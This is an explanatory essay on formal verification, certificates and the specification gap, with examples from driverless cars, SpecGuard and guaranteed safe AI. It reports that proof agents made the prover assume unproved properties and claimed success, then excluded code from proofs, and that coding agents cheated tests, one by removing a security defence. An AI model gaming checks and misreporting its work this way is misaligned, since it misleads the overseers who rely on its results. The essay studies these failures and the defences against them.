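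The proofs start from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library large numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 such programs, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those limits, each program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check a programmer has written into the code).

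The proofs establish far more than a fuzz test could, since a fuzz test tries only some of the inputs. But they don't show that a library gives the right answer unless an assertion happens to check for it. The same proofs could hold for an image decoder that turned every photograph black. They also don't cover parts of a library that the 239 programs never reach, or a processor that behaves differently from the model.

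The choice of property partly explains how one project could cover so many libraries. Nobody wants a program to crash on a malformed file, so the same criterion suits an image decoder and a font reader, and no one has to ask the developers what they intended. Driving has a few criteria like this, such as requiring the planner to always return a trajectory in time, but how much room to leave a cyclist isn't one of them.

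Philipp estimates that using an agent reduced the human work by a factor of roughly 20 to 40, counting the time spent preparing its instructions. The agent produced a version of FrodoKEM with six hours of human supervision, while an inexperienced developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable one. He warns that the estimate rests on this single comparison.

The agents also tried to bypass the prover. When one could not prove some properties of another encryption program, it had the prover assume them and reported success. After Philipp forbade this in his instructions, the agent excluded sections of code from the proof. He relies on human review to catch such evasions, because excluding code is sometimes legitimate. DafnyCert's validator automatically rejects certificates that contain unproved assumptions. It can do this because a certificate has a fixed and much narrower form.

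An AI's unreliability matters less when a sound checker tests its proofs, because the checker rejects invalid ones and the AI can try again. For this reason, Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, forecast that AI would make formal verification common. But the checker cannot detect a wrong specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes writing specifications and choosing assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but Philipp's two faulty programs support their argument.

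Cheap AI can help with that bottleneck too. The agent that completed DafnyCert's certificates cost 27 cents a method, and much of its work was inventing wrong programs that a specification would accept. An agent could similarly generate a thousand manoeuvres that look dangerous but that a distance rule permits. At ten seconds each, one person could judge them all in under three hours. Before anyone changed the rule, the company would still have to decide whose judgement counted when a passenger and a cyclist disagreed about a manoeuvre.

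## Using several independently written criteria

Engineers can build redundancy into the specification as well as the software. For example, when a passenger and a cyclist would judge a manoeuvre differently, a company could write a criterion for each of them and compare the two. Programs written from the same specification all inherit its omissions, but people who write specifications separately might leave out different things. Researchers tried using separately written specifications for nuclear software more than forty years ago, and AI models have now made the method practical for everyday programming tasks.

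### Early experiments with separate specifications

*Application of a Methodology for the Development and Validation* (Ramamoorthy, Mok and colleagues, 1981) describes a pilot program with features typical of nuclear power plant protection software. The project produced two specifications independently, both in a formal language. The researchers checked them against the functional requirements, then compared them by symbolic execution, which works through a specification using symbols in place of numbers. As a hypothetical example, if one specification required shutdown above 300 degrees and the other at 300 degrees or more, this comparison could show that they differ at exactly 300 degrees. Knight and Leveson point out that the team could repair such faults before anyone wrote the programs.

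Kelly and Avizienis instead gave programmers three specifications of one task: one in OBJ, a formal algebraic language, one in PDL, a semi-formal notation for program designs, and one in English. Knight and Leveson call their independence "syntactic only" because the same person wrote all three, and report that the experiment found 21 related faults. *An Empirical Investigation of the Effect of Formal Specifications on Program Diversity* (McVittie, Yamamoto and Kelly, 1992) cites evidence that the choice of language can strongly affect the resulting program, but an author who forgets a case in English will probably forget it in OBJ too.

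The 18 programs from this experiment failed often. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, give an average failure rate of 27% for a single program and 20% for a group of three, on 100 inputs that may have been chosen for their difficulty. Even if three programs were completely independent and each failed 27% of the time, a majority vote among them would still fail about 18% of the time. The programs were too unreliable for voting to help much, whatever specifications they came from, so the small improvement is weak evidence against separate specifications.

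Bishop found that fairly formal notations reduced ambiguity and incompleteness, but he was less sure that routinely writing several specifications was worthwhile. He expected developers to keep to one good method unless they could show that the specifications were mathematically equivalent. Much of the benefit may come from attempting this proof, because each place where it fails is a case that the specifications treat differently. Once the proof succeeds, the second specification can't reveal anything more about the first.

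Later experiments suggest that a careful process can remove many ambiguities from a single specification. Bishop reports that in a UCLA flight-control experiment with six programming languages, only two of 93 faults were shared faults related to the specification. One came from illegible text and the other from a failure to act on a change. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes tests of 20 programs in which only two of the seven similar faults were hard to detect, though both came from ambiguities in the specification.

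These procedures help when a specification confuses programmers. They help less when it is clear but wrong, and a second specification may repeat the error if both writers took it from the same source. Knight and Leveson note that separately developed versions must still share some form of requirements document. The reactor shutdown project that Bishop reviews used two specifications, but problems in the requirements still caused faults.

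According to Voas, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Reducing Uncertainty About Common-Mode Failures*, the Airbus A320 has two types of flight-control computer, built by different manufacturers to different functional specifications. But the paper also uses "functional diversity" for telling one program to search a list from end to end and another to search it by repeated halving. Two such specifications differ in method but share a goal, so they offer no protection if the goal is wrong.

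### Injecting faults into a specification

If engineers can't afford to write every part of a specification twice, they can try to find the parts where an error would do most damage. Voas and Kassab, in *Simulating Specification Errors and Ambiguities in Systems Employing Design Diversity*, do this by introducing artificial errors into several versions at once. Their method has four steps:

1. Run all the versions on a test input and record the voter's decision.
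2. Choose one instruction in the specification, such as how to calculate altitude, and find the code that carries it out in each version.
3. Change the calculated value in one version at random, and change it by the same amount in all the others.
4. Let the versions finish and see whether the voter's decision changes.

Adding the same amount preserves the differences between versions. If the error is −30, a version that calculated 40 continues with 10, and one that calculated 500 continues with 470. To simulate an ambiguity, the researchers would apply the error to only some of the versions, as if the teams that wrote them had read the sentence differently.

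Voas and Kassab tested the first kind of error on five student programs that controlled the traffic lights at a junction. The specification had 11 instructions, and 510 inputs for each gave 5,610 test cases. They excluded the 31% of cases where the five programs had no majority before any error was added. In 23% of the rest, the error changed the vote. The instruction for giving eastbound traffic a red light was the most sensitive, with the vote changing 164 times, on nearly half of its usable inputs. They suspect that simultaneous arrivals had confused several of the programmers, but the tests also exercised this instruction more than the others.

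A changed vote in this experiment is a different decision, but not necessarily a dangerous one. The method also works only on calculations that already exist. For example, an engineer could subtract ten metres from the safe distance in three driving programs and count how often the vote switches from braking to continuing. If it switches often, that distance deserves careful review. But if the specification never mentions cyclists, the engineer has no calculation to alter. Voas and Kassab acknowledge that they cannot easily simulate incomplete specifications.

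### How SpecGuard proves a conflict

AI models can now write the second formal description. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) applies this to programming tasks, which usually include a description of what the code should do and tests it must pass. If the two conflict, coding agents often cheat to pass the tests. In one trial, an agent removed a security defence to pass an altered test, although the description required it to keep the defence.

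SpecGuard looks for the conflict before the agent starts work. One AI agent reads the description and existing code, but not the tests, and writes a specification in Lean, a language whose proofs a small program can check. A second agent translates the tests into Lean. A third writes a connector, which matches each test's situation to the specification's inputs. SpecGuard then tries to prove

¬∃*f*. Spec(*f*) ∧ Test(*f*),

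which means that no program *f* can satisfy both the specification and the tests.

One description requires years to have four digits, with leading zeros. The altered test expects the year 1 to appear as "001", but the specification produces "0001". Once the three pieces of Lean code exist, the proof is easy because Lean can compute the specification's answer and check that it differs from the test's.

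Biyani and Dvijotham ran SpecGuard on 349 tasks whose tests they had altered to contradict the description. They compared it with a judge that took the majority of five verdicts from the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Result | SpecGuard | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict found | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Conflict formally proved | 51.1% | None |
| Conflict missed | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
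| False alarms on unaltered tasks | 6.0% | 2.3% |

The judge found slightly more conflicts, but whenever it missed one, it declared the task free of conflict. SpecGuard usually left the tasks undecided when it missed a conflict, so a person would know to look at them. With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, SpecGuard found 72.8% of the conflicts and proved 49.6%. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it found nine of 22 genuine conflicts from public software projects and proved eight of those nine.

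Swapping Spec and Test leaves the formula unchanged, so the proof cannot show which of the two expresses the intention. SpecGuard's designers assume that the description is right and the tests may be wrong. This was true in the main experiment because the designers had altered the tests. Suppose a company's description says that a car must leave at least 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist, but one of its tests requires the car to pass at one metre. SpecGuard could prove that no planner satisfies both, but someone would still have to decide whether the description is too cautious or the test is too lax.

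The proof also concerns the Lean translations, which may be unfaithful to the originals. A reviewer examined 60 certificates and judged 52 faithful, two weak and six spurious. In one case, an operation should have succeeded according to the description, but the altered test required it to cause an error. The conflict was real, but the connector reported a failed test without checking what the test required, so Lean would have accepted the same proof for any requirement.

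SpecGuard's specifications also calculate a single answer for each input, even where the description leaves the answer open. In 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered test concerned behaviour that the description never specified. Biyani and Dvijotham consider "inconclusive" the right verdict for such tasks, yet GPT-5.6 Sol produced certificates in 32% of its runs on them. The missing behaviour in the specifications presumably came from the existing code or the model's assumptions. A driving specification that set 1.2 metres as the only correct distance for passing a parked van would conflict with a test that required 1.3, although people would accept either.

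Most driving criteria allow a range of behaviour, so engineers need to search for a manoeuvre that one criterion accepts and the other rejects. For example, a car that passes at 1.2 metres satisfies "leave at least one metre" but violates "leave at least 1.5 metres". Looking for a contradiction would often miss such differences. These two criteria don't contradict each other, because a car that leaves two metres satisfies both. The search also needs something like SpecGuard's connector, since one criterion might measure from the car's mirror and the other from its door. Biyani and Dvijotham audited 99 wrong verdicts and found that 69% arose in the connector.

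### Combining three criteria in a moving car

Before a car is released, people can discuss each disagreement between the criteria and correct them. On the road, the car needs a rule for what to do when the criteria disagree. Suppose each of three criteria accepts 2% of bad manoeuvres and rejects 1% of good ones, and their errors are independent. The car could require all three to accept a manoeuvre, or at least two, or only one.

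If each of three criteria has a 0.02 probability of accepting a bad manoeuvre and a 0.01 probability of rejecting a good one, and their errors are independent, then requiring all three to accept lets a bad manoeuvre through with probability 0.02³ = 0.000008. But it blocks a good manoeuvre with probability 1 − 0.99³ = 0.0297, because any one criterion can reject it. A majority rule accepts a bad manoeuvre with probability 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.0012 and blocks a good one with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0003.

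Suppose all three authors also forgot about loads that stick out behind a lorry. Each criterion measures the gap to the lorry's body, so all three accept driving too close to the load. If such cases make up 0.5% of bad manoeuvres, the false acceptances rise to the figures in the last column.

| Rule | Bad manoeuvres accepted | Good manoeuvres rejected | Bad manoeuvres accepted with the shared omission |
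|---|---|---|---|
| One criterion alone | 2% | 1% | 2.49% |
| All three must accept | 0.0008% | 2.97% | 0.50% |
| At least two must accept | 0.12% | 0.03% | 0.62% |
| At least one must accept | 5.88% | 0.0001% | 6.35% |

Requiring all three criteria to approve a manoeuvre lets through about 150 times fewer bad manoeuvres than a majority vote if the criteria don't share the omission, but only about a fifth fewer if they do. None of the voting rules can get the rate below 0.5%, because all three criteria miss the protruding load. A shared prohibition would similarly make every voting rule reject some good manoeuvres. For example, if all three criteria banned crossing a solid line, no voting rule would let the car cross one to pass a broken-down van.

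The best rule also depends on how often the planner proposes something bad. Suppose it does so 100 times in a million manoeuvres. Requiring a manoeuvre to pass all three criteria then blocks about 29,700 good manoeuvres, compared with 300 under a majority rule. It also prevents about 0.12 more bad ones, so each additional bad manoeuvre prevented comes with roughly 250,000 extra unnecessary interventions. If one in 250,000 of those interventions caused an equally serious problem, such as a rear-end collision after sudden braking, the stricter rule would have no net benefit.

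False rejections matter less for a machine that can stop safely at any time. In a similar comparison for software, Bishop finds that shutting down whenever two programs disagree can carry as little as a third of the risk of a majority vote of three. With the criteria here, requiring two out of two to approve a manoeuvre would accept 0.04% of bad manoeuvres and reject 1.99% of good ones. A reactor operator might prefer that to a majority of three, but on a motorway, stopping for one manoeuvre in fifty would itself be dangerous.

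### The discursive dilemma

Majority voting has another problem when a decision depends on several judgments. A van has been standing in a car's lane for 20 seconds, just below the brow of a hill, and the car can see 120 metres of the oncoming lane. Three criteria agree that the car may overtake only if overtaking is needed and the oncoming lane is clear, but they define these conditions differently:

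- Criterion A treats overtaking as needed after the van has stood for 10 seconds, and requires 100 metres of visible, empty road.
- Criterion B also uses 10 seconds, but requires 150 metres.
- Criterion C waits 30 seconds, and requires 100 metres.

| | Overtaking is needed | The oncoming lane is clear | Overtake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Criterion B | Yes | No | No |
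| Criterion C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each criterion is consistent. By two votes to one, overtaking is needed and the lane is clear, but overtaking is also rejected by two votes to one. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had noticed the same pattern in courts, where a majority of judges can accept each element of a claim while a different majority rejects the claim.

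The car's behaviour therefore depends on where its designers put the voter. If the system votes on each of the two conditions, the car overtakes even though two of the three criteria rule it out. If the system votes on the manoeuvre, the car waits, and its log shows that overtaking was needed, the lane was clear and the car did not overtake. Avizienis says that a specification for several versions must define the points at which the system compares their results.

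Neither voting on the conditions nor voting on the manoeuvre is always better. Suppose overtaking is needed, and each of three criteria gets each condition wrong 10% of the time, independently. If the lane is clear, the car waits unnecessarily 5.5% of the time when the criteria vote on the conditions and 9.5% when they vote on the manoeuvre. If the lane is not clear, the car moves into the oncoming lane 2.7% of the time when they vote on the conditions and 2.3% when they vote on the manoeuvre.

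Requiring all three to agree avoids the inconsistency here, because all three accept the manoeuvre exactly when all three accept both conditions. But it brings back the high rate of false rejections. Designers could also use voting only for factual questions, such as whether the lane is empty, and decide in advance how long a car should wait behind a van.

### Finding faults through disagreement

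Several criteria may be more useful for finding mistakes before release than for controlling the car. With the error rates used above and no shared omission, at least one criterion accepts 5.88% of bad manoeuvres, but all three accept only about one in 7,400 of those. Reviewers who looked at every disagreement would therefore see nearly all the mistakes that any single criterion makes. In a million manoeuvres with 100 bad ones, the criteria would disagree on about 29,700, only about six of them bad. Judging these disagreements at ten seconds each would take one person a little over 80 hours.

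Criteria can disagree without any of them being wrong. Comparing the 11-metre and 90-metre readings of the German distance rule would show that "suddenly" needs a definition, but not which definition to choose. It would also miss anything that both readings omit, such as whether the car keeps making the driver behind it brake.

Reviewers would never see the protruding loads either, because all three criteria accept those manoeuvres. A fourth author might help, but not one who works from the same requirements document and has the same idea of what a lorry looks like. A criterion based on different information is more likely to catch the protruding loads. Canada's nuclear regulator took a similar approach in a draft guide that Voas and colleagues quote. Reactors there must have two independent shutdown systems, and where both rely on software, the guide recommends that they also differ in function,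 sensors and timing.

A company could compare a geometric rule with the paths that human drivers recently took along the same road. At a thin pole, the lidar certificate's criterion would let the car drive straight on, but the recorded paths would bend around the pole if anyone had driven there since it appeared. This disagreement would expose the omission even if nobody had thought of poles. The recordings are also flawed because they include drivers' bad habits. If drivers routinely pass cyclists too closely and the geometric rule permits the same gap, the two criteria will agree, and the company will need to ask cyclists to learn about the problem.

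## Can the specification gap be certified closed?

A company that compares its rules with recorded driving, and asks cyclists about close passes, will find some of what the rules leave out. It can then correct the rules and search again. But however long it continues, it cannot obtain a certificate that nothing is missing. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A certificate relates formal objects. It shows that an output satisfies a written criterion, or that one written criterion implies another, under written assumptions.
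2. Intended behaviour is partly unrecorded.
3. Any record of intended behaviour is a further criterion.

It follows that no certificate can show that a criterion equals the intended behaviour.

Suppose a company doubts its rule about obstacles above a certain width. It writes a fuller rule, which forbids driving into anything that would injure someone or damage the car, and proves that the two rules allow the same behaviour. The company still has to ask whether the fuller rule is right. Driving over a fire hose harms neither the car nor anyone nearby, so the rule allows it, but doing so may cut off the firefighters' water. The company could write a third rule that covers hoses, but it would have to check that rule too.

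The argument rules out only a proof that a criterion matches what people want. A criterion may still happen to match, and there may be excellent evidence that it nearly does.

### Smith on proofs of correctness

The argument goes back at least to *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), a talk about accidental nuclear war. Smith describes how an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles on 5 October 1960. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals, which the station's designers had not foreseen. The people assessing the threat thought an attack unlikely, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York at the time.

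Smith argues that a proof of correctness would not have prevented the false alarm. Such a proof shows that a program satisfies a specification. Both are formal descriptions that rely on the same model of the world. If that model omits the moon, the proof can still succeed. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

In one of his examples, a specification asks for two numbers whose product is *C*. Given 14, a program can return 1 and 14, although the user wanted 2 and 7. If the specification forbids 1, the program can return −1 and −14. In another example, a customer orders a refrigerator by specifying its temperature, power, price and volume. A cold plastic bag might meet the specification, and so might a refrigerator that fires projectiles when opened. But it would reject a good refrigerator if someone ran a toaster inside.

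The first specification needs only a few corrections. Requiring whole numbers greater than 1, whenever such numbers exist, is probably enough. But nobody can say which correction to the refrigerator specification would be the last.

Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, goes further, writing in a passage quoted by egdaylight that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". Her claim fits the driving cases less well, because perception errors contributed heavily to both the Uber and Cruise crashes.

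### Why more reviewers may not help

Krentsel and colleagues reach Smith's conclusion by asking what a certificate of closure would require. Someone would have to show that, in every relevant situation, the criterion permits exactly what the people entitled to judge would accept. One approach would be to record their judgement of every situation in advance, but this faces three obstacles. First, people can often judge a particular case without being able to state the rule behind their judgement. Second, they discover some of what they want only when something unexpected happens. For example, a company may not realise that a person should approve large refunds until its AI agent has processed a four-figure one. Third, nobody can list every relevant situation without a model of the world that is known to omit nothing important.

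Krentsel and colleagues also doubt that extra reviewers can close the gap. Ten reviewers who rely on the same requirements, model and context may find more bugs, but they add no evidence that the requirements capture what people want. If a requirements document omits thin poles, comparing the code with it ten times won't reveal the omission.

This is true of the documents, but most reviewers know things the documents don't contain. An engineer who reads the lidar criterion and asks about poles is using knowledge of real roads, which is new evidence. An AI model trained on a lot of human writing could ask the same question. But reviewers with similar training probably share blind spots, so a tenth reviewer is likely to add much less than the first.

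In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) planted 46 faults in three programs and compared tests written by the AI agent that built each program with tests written by a separate AI verifier. The verifier, which started without the builder's conversation or tests, detected more of the faults and exposed ambiguities in the specifications, though its tests occasionally expected the wrong answer. Using a verifier from a different AI company did not improve detection. The experiment counted faults against the specification, so it shows the value of a fresh reading but does not test whether the specification described what anyone wanted.

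### Tasks with a complete specification

Some tasks escape the argument because the second premise is false for them. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an 8-bit adder, a circuit that takes two whole numbers from 0 to 255 and returns

(*x* + *y*) mod 256,

so that 200 and 100 give 44. If this is all anyone wants from the adder, the criterion records the whole intention. A proof, or a test of all 65,536 pairs of inputs, then shows that the adder does what people want.

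The proof does not show that the specification covers everything people want from the adder. They may also care about its speed, power consumption or tolerance of heat. A buyer who expected a warning when the sum passed 255 would consider 44 a mistake.

Parts of a driving system, like the adder, can be specified almost completely. Two examples are "The planner returns a trajectory within 100 milliseconds" and "the code calculates the safe-distance formula". Krentsel and colleagues add that improving existing software is easier than writing it from scratch, because the old program provides a reference. A company moving a trusted planner to a faster chip can require the same trajectories as before, but the new version will then have the old one's faults.

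Limiting where the car drives helps less. Smith thought modelling had the best prospects in "systematic domains", where people can define the relevant objects and relationships clearly in advance. He gave warehouse inventories as an example and contrasted them with situations that depend on what people intend to do. A motorway traffic jam is more systematic than a street outside a school, but a police officer can still wave cars onto the hard shoulder. Waymo's cars met a construction closure and a police block on California's freeways. The objection therefore holds for components and narrow engineering tasks, but not for a whole car on a public road.

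### A criterion set by the regulator

A regulator could also declare that it wants only compliance with a written rule. Germany could end the argument over "suddenly" by specifying a distance in metres in its traffic regulations. Such a decision would settle some questions. People have little reason to prefer driving on the right except that everyone else does, so a rule about which side to use largely creates the intention it records. Following distances are partly like this too, because drivers need to know what to expect of each other.

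But people can also judge the rule. If the law required only 11 metres between cars at 108 kilometres an hour and pile-ups became common, most drivers would call the crashes unacceptable and the required distance too short, even though the cars had complied.

Smith describes how an intention can change as people turn it into instructions. In Smith's example, the public wants peace, the president takes this to mean a strong defence, and the defence department takes that to mean nuclear weapons. Several steps later, a technician writes a program that responds to the difference between two voltages on a wire. The technician can follow that instruction perfectly without serving the public's wish for peace. Smith asks whose intention should count, and a regulator can settle this only if everyone else accepts its decision as final.

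For driving, then, a regulator can close the gap between a criterion and a company's legal duty. Closing it matters a great deal to the company, but it doesn't show that pedestrians would accept the result. Regulators often prefer to leave room for judgement, as the UN rules do by using a competent human driver as the standard.

### Certificates that contain human judgements

A certificate could include people's judgements directly, which challenges the first premise. For example, a hundred people might watch an animation of a manoeuvre and sign their approval, and a checker could confirm the signatures. That would be good evidence about that one manoeuvre, but a car continuously chooses new ones, and people don't have time to vote on each.

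A model trained on such judgements could answer quickly enough. It might also flag a thin pole as a problem even if nobody had written a rule about poles, because it would have learned from judgements that people never turned into rules. It seems to record what people intended, rather than just add another criterion.

Krentsel and colleagues reply that past judgements do not determine what people would say about new cases. Suppose reviewers approved every pass that left a cyclist at least 1.5 metres of room and rejected every pass that left less than one metre. A model that draws the line at 1.1 metres and one that draws it at 1.4 both agree with all these judgements, but they disagree about a pass at 1.25 metres. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a deeper difficulty in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Reward learning tries to infer from data what people value, but with most kinds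 of data, even an infinite amount would be compatible with more than one answer.

A planner can make the model's mistakes more harmful by searching through many options. If the model wrongly approves one bad trajectory in 10,000, and the planner considers 1,000 bad trajectories before a decision, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10%,

assuming that the mistakes are independent. A planner that chooses the highest score may then select a trajectory because the model has overrated it. Dalrymple and colleagues connect this problem with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target.

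A more capable model would make fewer mistakes, but a certificate would still show only that the model had accepted the trajectory. The third premise therefore holds, because the model is now the criterion and people cannot read its parameters to see what that criterion omits.

A learned model could still narrow the gap considerably. When two models disagree about 1.25 metres, the company has a useful question to ask cyclists. Krentsel and colleagues recommend searching for such cases before release and having the system request human judgement when it meets a case unlike those people have already judged.

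### A short list of agreed harms

A driving criterion can be useful without matching the intended behaviour exactly. People disagree about how long a car should wait behind a van, but almost everyone agrees that it shouldn't run over a pedestrian. A company could certify that its car avoids a few agreed harms and use other methods to judge the rest of its driving.

This objection accepts the argument but makes it less important, and it is the most successful one for driving. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that engineers can sometimes define safety for a whole system when they cannot define correct behaviour for its parts. Nobody can specify exactly which images contain a pedestrian, but "the car does not hit a pedestrian" is fairly clear. For harms like this, most of the remaining difficulty is in the model gap, because any proof depends on assumptions about how pedestrians move and how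 well the brakes work.

Even a short list can omit something important. If Cruise had certified that its cars would never drive into a person, that rule might not have covered dragging the pedestrian in San Francisco, because she was already underneath the car after the first impact.

The car also needs a version of the rule that it can check, and that version may be weaker than the rule itself. The lidar certificate leaves out small obstacles, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety covers only crashes that would be the car's fault.

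Dalrymple and colleagues suggest "conservative" conditions, which are stricter than safety requires. These suit a machine that can safely do nothing, but a car on a motorway must keep acting to stay safe.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want AI systems in critical uses to come with quantitative guarantees. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it will not. With a world model, the specification can refer to outcomes such as injuries, whereas the lidar certificate could refer only to laser points.

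One proposal for an automated car includes a rulebook of ranked rules and a smaller set of rules for a backup system. Monitors would check during the drive whether the world model's assumptions still held, and the backup would take over if they didn't.

The proposal ranks ways to obtain a specification by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The driving examples in this table are illustrative.

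| Level | Specification | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The company relies on general testing |
| 1 | Human judges use their intuition | Reviewers watch recorded drives |
| 2 | An AI system interprets ordinary language | A language model applies "give cyclists plenty of room" |
| 3 | People write formal rules for limited properties | A safe-distance formula |
| 4 | Formal rules use some learned concepts | Keep 1.5 metres from anything a neural network identifies as a cyclist |
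| 5 | AI writes the parts and people audit them | Lawyers check an AI's formal version of the traffic code |
| 6 | People write formal rules for comprehensive properties | A full definition of harm on the road |
| 7 | The specification covers everything people might want | A criterion with no specification gap |

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications become harder to write as a system's tasks become more open-ended. They expect AI to help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two proposed specifications differ. They write that society would ideally decide how much risk to accept through collective deliberation. Each of these methods could narrow the gap without anyone certifying that it is closed.

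### What the critics answered

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whom the position paper thanks for his feedback, objects that the approach has not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit". Its supporters still have to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather work directly on threat modelling, identifying what could go wrong and how.

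*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, software would struggle to obtain accurate enough models and data. Dickson is therefore extremely sceptical that formal verification will soon provide strong guarantees against major threats from AI. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by someone who co-wrote the position paper, later replied to a range of critics and named these two critiques as the most substantive.

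The position paper itself answers part of the criticism. Every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, Dalrymple and colleagues argue, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit. They also show how a guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for *n* steps will meet its specification with probability at least

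(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for that hour is only 96.5%, which is far too weak for driving. Limiting the risk to one in a million per hour would require an ε of about three in 100 billion, and the proof cannot show that the world model is this accurate. The formula also covers only the model gap, so even a perfect world model would not fix a specification that omits thin poles.

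Hatfield-Dodds is right that the problem has moved, but it may be easier to examine in its new place. A regulator can read a list of assumptions and object that tyres grip less well on ice. This advantage shrinks as the specification grows. Threat modelling is also still needed, because someone has to think of the thin pole before a proof can rule out hitting it.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop this approach. David Dalrymple led it first and Nora Ammann leads it now. Both co-wrote the position paper. The programme began in mid-2024 and will finish at the end of 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. The organisers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should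 act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

Those plans have changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so a dedicated team to develop the programme's machine-learning methods no longer seemed worth funding. General models would soon have many of the same abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it also cancelled a planned second phase of cyber-physical applications, in which software affects physical processes, and turned to cybersecurity.

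In December 2026, ARIA was inviting proposals for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main properties, "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A separate team will attack each verified system to look for weaknesses.

The programme has therefore not shown that anyone can write an adequate specification for a car in traffic. Security software is an easier place to start, because the specification "only someone with the key can read the message" covers much of what its users want. But the faulty encryption programs that Philipp described had important omissions too.

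Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan for ARIA's programme, that as AI makes proofs easier to find, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". ARIA is funding tools that help people express what they want and show them edge cases and counterexamples, as well as research on how affected groups could agree on acceptable risks. If this succeeds, the specifications should be "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". This is a more modest goal than certifying that the two are equal, and the argument does not rule it out.

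### Relying on a certificate

Nobody can certify the gap closed for a whole car, but a company can narrow it and estimate how much remains. Suppose it takes a random sample of 3,000 manoeuvres that its criterion accepts, and reviewers object to none of them. If more than 0.1% of all accepted manoeuvres were objectionable, the sample would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one. At ten seconds per manoeuvre, the review would take a little over eight hours.

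To reduce the limit to one in a million, reviewers would have to judge about three million manoeuvres, which would take around 8,300 hours. Either result would apply only to the kinds of road and traffic in the sample, and to what those reviewers thought at the time. Krentsel and colleagues expect better AI to resolve common omissions and leave rarer ones, so the next important omission may take longer to find.

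Once a trustworthy checker has accepted a certificate, anyone deciding whether to rely on it should mostly examine its criterion and assumptions. A city considering cars with the lidar certificate should check what objects stand in its lanes. If the city closes some lanes at night with thin metal posts, the certificate doesn't cover a hazard that the cars will meet regularly, and the city should require another safeguard. The same omission may matter little on a motorway where such posts are very rare.

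Developers can make omissions easier to find. Sion and April propose a "Verification Contract" that states what the evidence must demonstrate. A person approves it before any implementation exists, and it lists any questions the specification leaves open for people to answer. The final report sets out what the evidence supports, what it contradicts and what nobody has verified. It gives no overall trust score because there is no established way to combine such different kinds of evidence. Sion and April's experiment did not test the contract or the report, but a similar report on the lidar certificate could list narrow obstacles as unverified, so the city would not have to work that out from the spacing limits.

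Smith considered a proof "at best added insurance" on top of experience with a system in real use. He was writing about missile defence, where nobody could safely gain that experience. But a car company can gain it gradually, starting with a few cars on roads where its assumptions are most likely to hold.

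## How standards, regulators and operators handle the gap

In most countries, a company needs an authority's approval before it can run even a few driverless cars on public roads. The authority has to decide how much evidence is enough, and the law has to define what counts as good driving. Engineers have written standards for finding hazards that arise even when every part of the car works.

### What an approval attests

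Under the UN's new rules, an authority has to judge whether the manufacturer's evidence is credible. It may also demand audits, demonstrations or further tests, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a guide to the January 2026 draft by the law firm Sidley. An approval therefore means that qualified people examined the evidence and found the manufacturer's argument convincing.

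A checked certificate establishes much less than an authority's judgment that a car is safe, but it establishes it more firmly. Anyone who runs the checker gets the same answer, while two authorities could read the same evidence about a car and disagree without either making a mistake.

But an approval, unlike a certificate, provides a way to deal with problems that arise later. If a city starts putting thin posts in its lanes, the lidar monitor will go on accepting certificates. An approved company has to monitor its cars, notice that they are hitting posts and do something about it. If it doesn't, the authority can withdraw the approval.

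The United States has no approval of this kind. Sidley notes that manufacturers there declare for themselves that their vehicles comply with federal standards.

### ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

ISO 26262 assumes that a car's intended function is safe, as ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) confirms. ISO 26262 therefore covers a broken brake sensor but did not cover Tesla's rolling stops, because the cars were doing what their designers had specified.

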